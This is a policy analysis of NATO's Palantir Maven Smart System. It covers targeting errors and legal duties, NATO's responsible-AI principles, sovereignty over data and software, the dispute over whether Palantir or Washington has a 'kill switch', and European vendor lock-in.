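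Faster targeting also produces more wrong targets when there are errors in the data. If one target record in 200 is wrong, processing 100 targets a day produces one wrong target every two days, while processing 1,000 produces five a day. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up this type of error if it simply copied existing military tasks.

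Defenders answer that better software would lower the error rate. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab, because software can compare old and new satellite images and detect a new wall. Reviewers could have requested that comparison, though it is unclear whether they did. Albergotti's argument is a good reason to make the comparison part of every review. But a military that attacks ten times as many targets has to cut its error rate by 90 percent just to keep the number of errors the same. Lewis also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

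Another objection is that the system blurs responsibility. After a bad strike, the commander can blame the software, the company can blame the data, and the analysts can say that somebody else should have checked it. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) rejects the commander's excuse. Crootof groups Minab with a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. The 2015 strike happened before Project Maven existed, so the military can make this kind of mistake without it.

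Lubecke considers MSS NATO a step forward in accountability. His view has some merit, because the task force's audit trail would preserve a history that is hard to reconstruct from phone calls and printouts. The trail's value depends on whether anyone has to examine it and publish the result. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), complains that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

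### What the law requires before an attack

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If they doubt whether a school is being used for military purposes, they must presume it is not. Every NATO member except the United States and Türkiye has joined the protocol, though the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

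The International Committee of the Red Cross says these duties remain with people whatever software they use. It has called for more reliable data and for militaries to preserve independent human judgment.

Much depends on the word "feasible", which means practicable in the circumstances. An officer may have only minutes to verify a launcher that is about to drive away, but has far longer to verify a building that has been on a list for years. At Minab, the necessary information was public. According to EconoTimes, a UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though no court has ruled on it.

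Maven's defenders can argue that it makes more verification feasible, since an officer can compare several sources in one place. If so, the software also raises the legal standard for its users, because a commander who could have seen a recent image within seconds has less excuse for relying on an old one.

### NATO's principles of responsible use

In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO adopted six principles for its use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The allies later created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice, partly by developing a certification standard.

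MSS NATO does best on traceability because its audit trail shows where a record came from, although the trail does not explain why a model flagged it. Restrictions on how staff may use nations' data help with lawfulness, but each target still needs a legal review. Responsibility requires a named person to answer for a decision, and neither NCIA nor Lubecke has said who that is in targeting.

The strategy calls for testing reliability within well-defined uses. NCIA's confirmation that the software met its unpublished requirements is little evidence of how reliable it is in targeting. Governability includes being able to notice unintended behaviour and switch a system off, as the American soldiers did with their algorithms. Mitigating bias would involve checking, for instance, whether a model trained on desert data works in a Baltic winter.

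A published assessment against the six principles could answer many of these questions. NCIA's announcement does not mention one, and neither did Lubecke or Colonel David when they spoke to SIGNAL Media after the system received its security accreditation in June 2026. That accreditation concerns secrecy, so it does not replace an assessment against the principles. NATO may have assessed the system internally, but outsiders cannot tell from its public statements about the purchase and the accreditation whether MSS NATO meets the alliance's own standards for targeting.

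## Who controls the system, and how far NATO depends on Palantir

If NATO's commanders plan operations and choose targets with MSS NATO, they need it to keep working in a crisis, even one in which the United States and its allies disagree. Colonel David says NATO has "full sovereignty" over the system. Digital sovereignty usually means the ability to control the data, software and infrastructure one relies on. NATO has the most control over the data and servers and the least over the software's code.

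### Data, servers and keys

David told SIGNAL Media that NATO owns all its data in the system and keeps it on its own servers in its own data centre. Fiona Bradley, a deployment strategist at Palantir, similarly said that NATO's networks host the software, NATO personnel operate it, and Palantir owns none of its customers' data. Both have an interest in reassuring people, but a false answer would be risky because NATO's security officials could expose it.

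If Palantir withdrew, NATO would lose the software but keep the data and the older systems that much of it came from. Washington could also withdraw and stop sharing American intelligence, and NATO's ownership of the servers would not help. In many operations, losing that intelligence would probably hurt NATO more than losing the software.

ThreatCluster's *NATO Integrates AI-Powered Solutions to Enhance Military Intelligence* (2026), an AI-written summary, contradicts David about the servers. It says Maven Smart System runs on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. If that were true of NATO's version, a second American company could interrupt it.

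The version of Maven that NATO's headquarters use probably does not run on AWS. The summary concerns an industry day in November 2025 and does not specify which copy runs on AWS. It may have been a demonstration copy for outside companies to try. The first-hand evidence favours David. SHAPE confirms on the Joint Warfare Centre's site that the system is accredited for NATO's classified network, and Bradley's account comes from Palantir. Still, none of these statements rules out a cloud company's equipment inside a NATO building.

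Encryption keys matter as much as servers, because nobody can read encrypted data without them. If a supplier held the only keys, NATO could lose access to its data even if it owned the building, the machines and the files. NATO presumably holds the keys on its own classified network, but neither David nor Bradley told SIGNAL Media who holds them.

### Code, updates and maintenance

Bradley also said that the alliance owns all the MSS NATO software. This can hardly include the source code of the underlying platform, which Palantir sells to many other customers. NATO more likely owns its installed copy and the applications its staff have built, and has a licence for the rest. The licence terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether NATO could legally keep using the software after the contract ended.

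According to David, NATO controls all revisions and updates. That would let NATO decide what to install and when, and prevent Palantir from changing the system without permission. But NATO still relies on Palantir to write the updates, and the system would gradually become outdated if the company stopped.

According to AFCEA, David told the Brussels conference that Palantir's engineers provide the software and system models, while military staff build applications on top. Without the engineers, NATO's staff could probably keep the system running and repair their own applications, but a fault deep in the platform would be much harder to fix without the source code and people who know it.

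NATO control is also different from European control. The officers who lead Task Force Maven, David and Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke, are both in the US Army.

US export law applies to Palantir wherever its customers keep their servers. The rules can cover software, updates and technical help as well as weapons, and the government can suspend or revoke an export licence. Palantir could therefore be legally barred from supporting NATO even if it wanted to continue. An export ban would not by itself disable a copy that NATO had already installed. The export licences that MSS NATO depends on, if any, are not public.

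### The "kill switch" dispute

These questions became urgent in October 2026 because of another American product, Starshield, a military-grade satellite service that runs on SpaceX's Starlink network. Gray (2026) reported for Reuters in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* that new restrictions had stopped Ukrainian terminals from working on fast-moving platforms. This made it harder to use interceptor drones against Russian attacks.

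Kyiv accused Washington on 13 October of slowing Starlink service, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026). President Trump had earlier demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries, and Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the US military decides the limits, while Trump denied responsibility.

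European policymakers worried that Washington could cut off other American defence technology. On 21 October Louis Mosley, Palantir's executive vice president for the UK and Europe, told Reuters that customers have full operational control of the software they buy. "There are no kill switches," he said, and neither Palantir nor the US government could "reach in and switch it off".

This is fairly credible as a statement about remote shutdown. SpaceX can restrict a Starshield terminal from its own network because the terminal constantly needs SpaceX's satellites, whereas MSS NATO is software installed on NATO's servers. Militaries normally keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so Palantir would have no direct line for sending a shutdown command. The company also has a strong commercial reason to be truthful, because the discovery of a hidden switch would ruin its sales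 to foreign militaries.

Software can be written to disable itself on a certain date or when a licence expires, even without an outside connection. To rule that out, NATO or a party it trusts would have to inspect the code. The cybersecurity expert Dennis-Kenji Kipker has criticised Palantir's "black box" design, according to *Europe's answer to Palantir?*, a report by Koschyk and Joslyn (2026) for the German broadcaster DW.

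The best outside support for Mosley comes from Poland. Its defence ministry says that Polish intelligence services vetted Maven and that the supplier will not be able to shut it down remotely, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland's deal with Palantir* (2026). But the ministry is defending its own purchase, and its assurance is about Poland's system, not NATO's.

Mosley's answer does not cover a slower loss of support. If Washington ordered Palantir to stop serving NATO, officers would probably still have the same map and data the next day. But if someone found a security flaw in the platform weeks later, Palantir could not send a fix. NATO would have to isolate the affected part or accept the risk, and its security officials might reconsider the accreditation. New sensors and AI models would also become harder to connect. The system would probably decline over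 months, not days, but NATO has not published any test of running it without Palantir.

Britain's contract with Palantir gives some idea of how much support such software needs. Every three months, the Ministry of Defence checks whether the platform was available when required and whether Palantir responded to faults within the agreed times, which depend on how critical the fault is. Mosley told Reuters that "many, many customers" run the software independently of Palantir. He did not name them or say how long any had run it without updates.

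Washington has less reason to cut off NATO than to cut off Ukraine, because American officers at NATO's headquarters also use MSS NATO and an American general traditionally commands SHAPE. A member state's own Maven system is more exposed, since Washington could restrict support for it without harming American staff. Even so, Washington could gain influence in a dispute just by threatening a cut-off.

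Mosley also said, in a statement quoted in Harici's *NATO deploys Palantir AI software to track Russian troop movements*, "If NATO were to go to war, it would fight that war using Palantir." He is selling the product, and NATO has not confirmed so large a role. But the more NATO relies on Palantir, the more harm even a gradual loss of support would do in a war.

### How member states have chosen

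At least eleven European countries use some Palantir software, not necessarily Maven, according to an investigation by Follow the Money and its partners described in *Palantir* (Gielewska, Flis and Pawłowska, 2026). Governments that share MSS NATO at the alliance's headquarters have made very different choices for their own forces.

In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying Maven, calling it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Mosley replied in October that customers decide whether Palantir staff help run the system, and that any who do are security-cleared citizens of the country concerned. His reply answers much of the objection about access, but not Germany's wider concern about relying on a US vendor. He also did not explain how the citizenship rule works for an alliance of 32 countries.

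France is developing its own AI-powered command system, Arcadia, which it tested during a NATO exercise in mid-2026. General Patrick Justel, the deputy chief of the French Army staff, said the question was whether to "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions. An exercise can help show whether Arcadia works alongside NATO's system, but it does not establish that Arcadia can do everything Maven can.

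Developing an alternative to Palantir can be slow. *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*, from the newsletter The Wald Brief, reports that France's earlier Artemis programme, intended as a rival to Palantir, went through years of delays. But it also reports that French intelligence services chose ArgonOS, from the French company ChapsVision, to replace Palantir's Gotham software.

The Dutch military uses Palantir, but in mid-2026 the country's House of Representatives called for an alternative within two years, preferably from European contractors. A replacement would still need a government decision, a budget and a working product.

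The United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence signed a follow-on agreement with Palantir on 30 December 2025, worth £240.6 million and due to run from April 2026 to the end of March 2029, according to Cabinet Office procurement records (2026). It awarded the contract without a competition. The agreement covers Palantir's data-analysis software across British defence, so the price is not that of a single Maven system.

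In June 2026, **Poland's** defence ministry was consulting European companies in an attempt to leave its planned deal with Palantir, according to Intelligence Online's *Varsovie accélère ses consultations pour s'extirper de Palantir* (2026). Poland still signed the deal on 27 November, for five years and about $300 million. The term begins when the country's cyber command puts the system, which Poland calls Saturn, into service.

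The Polish government has been more specific about control than NATO. Its defence minister says that the armed forces alone will keep all keys, servers and information, and that the system will record every log-in (Großwald, *Poland Signs a Five-Year Contract With Palantir for the Maven Smart System*, 2026). These commitments are useful but do not specify who can repair the software.

The deal is also temporary, and Świerczyński (2026), in *Czar czy czort?*, calls it a five-year "subscription". He argues that the Polish army needs such a system and that one it built itself could not catch up within a few years. Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, warned that the purchase would deepen dependence on the United States and weaken the prospects of European alternatives. Protesters had demanded an independent, public audit of the risks before the signing.

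A country that expects a war soon cannot use software that may be ready in 2031. But if every country makes that calculation separately, European companies get neither the orders nor the military users they need to improve their products. Oren (2026) reported in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* that Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, has called officials in Europe reckless for moving away from US suppliers. The risk of going without working software is real, though Karp has a commercial interest in stressing it.

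### Why changing supplier is difficult

Vendor lock-in occurs when changing supplier would be so expensive or disruptive that the customer stays. Britain's Ministry of Defence described this problem when it justified its direct award to Palantir. The ministry's systems use a Palantir architecture that only Palantir can license and fully support. To change supplier, the ministry said, it would have to rebuild that architecture, get the new systems accredited for secret information, and retrain its personnel. It also expected disruption to military operations and a loss of compatibility with allies.

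The ministry had a reason to emphasise these difficulties, since the law allows a direct award when changing supplier would cause disproportionate technical problems. The difficulties are still plausible, and after little more than a year NATO would face most of them if it replaced Palantir. It has connected databases to the company's platform, obtained accreditation, trained users across its headquarters and encouraged staff to build applications, each of which makes MSS NATO more useful and harder to replace.

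The need for compatible software ties Palantir's customers to each other as well as to the company. In 2025 SHAPE justified buying from Palantir without competition partly on the grounds that nine NATO countries used Maven. Nine months later, the British ministry described its own Palantir software as interoperable with the "Palantir systems" of NATO and other allies, and listed this interoperability among the things it might lose. Poland then assessed whether its choice would work with NATO's commands, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026).

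Each decision was reasonable on its own, but together they make the next customer more likely to choose Palantir. A rival must now both offer good software and persuade a government that the software will work with everyone else's Palantir systems. A public demonstration of Arcadia exchanging data reliably with MSS NATO, in both directions and with access restrictions intact, would weaken this argument considerably.

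### Whether open interfaces make it easier to leave

NATO has responded to concerns about dependence by saying that MSS NATO is open to other suppliers. When NCIA announced the purchase, it said SHAPE planned to use the platform to adopt new AI models and simulation tools from North America and Europe. More than 80 vendors took part in the November 2025 industry day, where algorithms from the French company Safran.AI analysed satellite data. David says that event led to the European products already connected to the system.

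European add-ons reduce one kind of dependence on Palantir, because NATO can use Safran.AI's satellite image analysis instead of Palantir's without replacing the whole system. European companies also gain military users, which partly answers Klicki's concern. But their products reach those users through Palantir's platform. If NATO left Palantir, the companies would have to connect their tools to another system, so having many add-ons could make leaving harder.

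How hard it would be for NATO to leave Palantir's platform depends more on what it can export than on what it can connect to it. Some parts should be easy to move, because the older source systems are still in place and another supplier's software should be able to read security labels that follow NATO standards. Work done inside the platform is harder to move, such as the rules that translate each database into the shared ontology, the links between records, and the applications staff have built. An export of a million reports would be much less useful without the information about which reports describe the same missile launcher.

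NATO took about 15 months to go from signing the Maven contract to full technical operational capability, with a product that already existed. Replacing it with a similarly mature product would probably take at least that long, plus the time to hold a competition, so two years or more seems realistic. By that estimate, the Dutch parliament's two-year target looks tight.

NATO could shorten a switch to another platform by requiring Palantir to export the ontology and its links in a documented format, and by practising the switch with a second platform. It could also ask for source-code escrow, in which a third party holds the code and releases it if the supplier stops providing support. It is not publicly known whether the MSS NATO contract includes any of these protections.

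NATO has been more cautious in buying its next large data platform, a system to help command air operations. On 7 July 2026, after a competition, it awarded contracts to Palantir, Anduril (United States) and Athea (France). Each will install its product in NATO's own environment, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026). NATO will test the products against its requirements and in realistic missions, ask for final offers, and then choose one.

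This gives NATO the side-by-side comparison and competing prices it lacked when it bought Maven. It is also good evidence that NATO considers at least two other companies capable enough to test on this kind of work, though commanding air operations is a different job from MSS NATO's.

The competition will not prevent lock-in by itself, because NATO still plans to use a single product for the long term. NCIA says the design will use open standards, which should help if they cover exporting data and its structure as well as connecting new tools. If Palantir wins, NATO will rely on the same company in two important areas. If Anduril or Athea wins, NATO will have to make the winner's platform work with MSS NATO every day, which will show how open Palantir's system is in practice.
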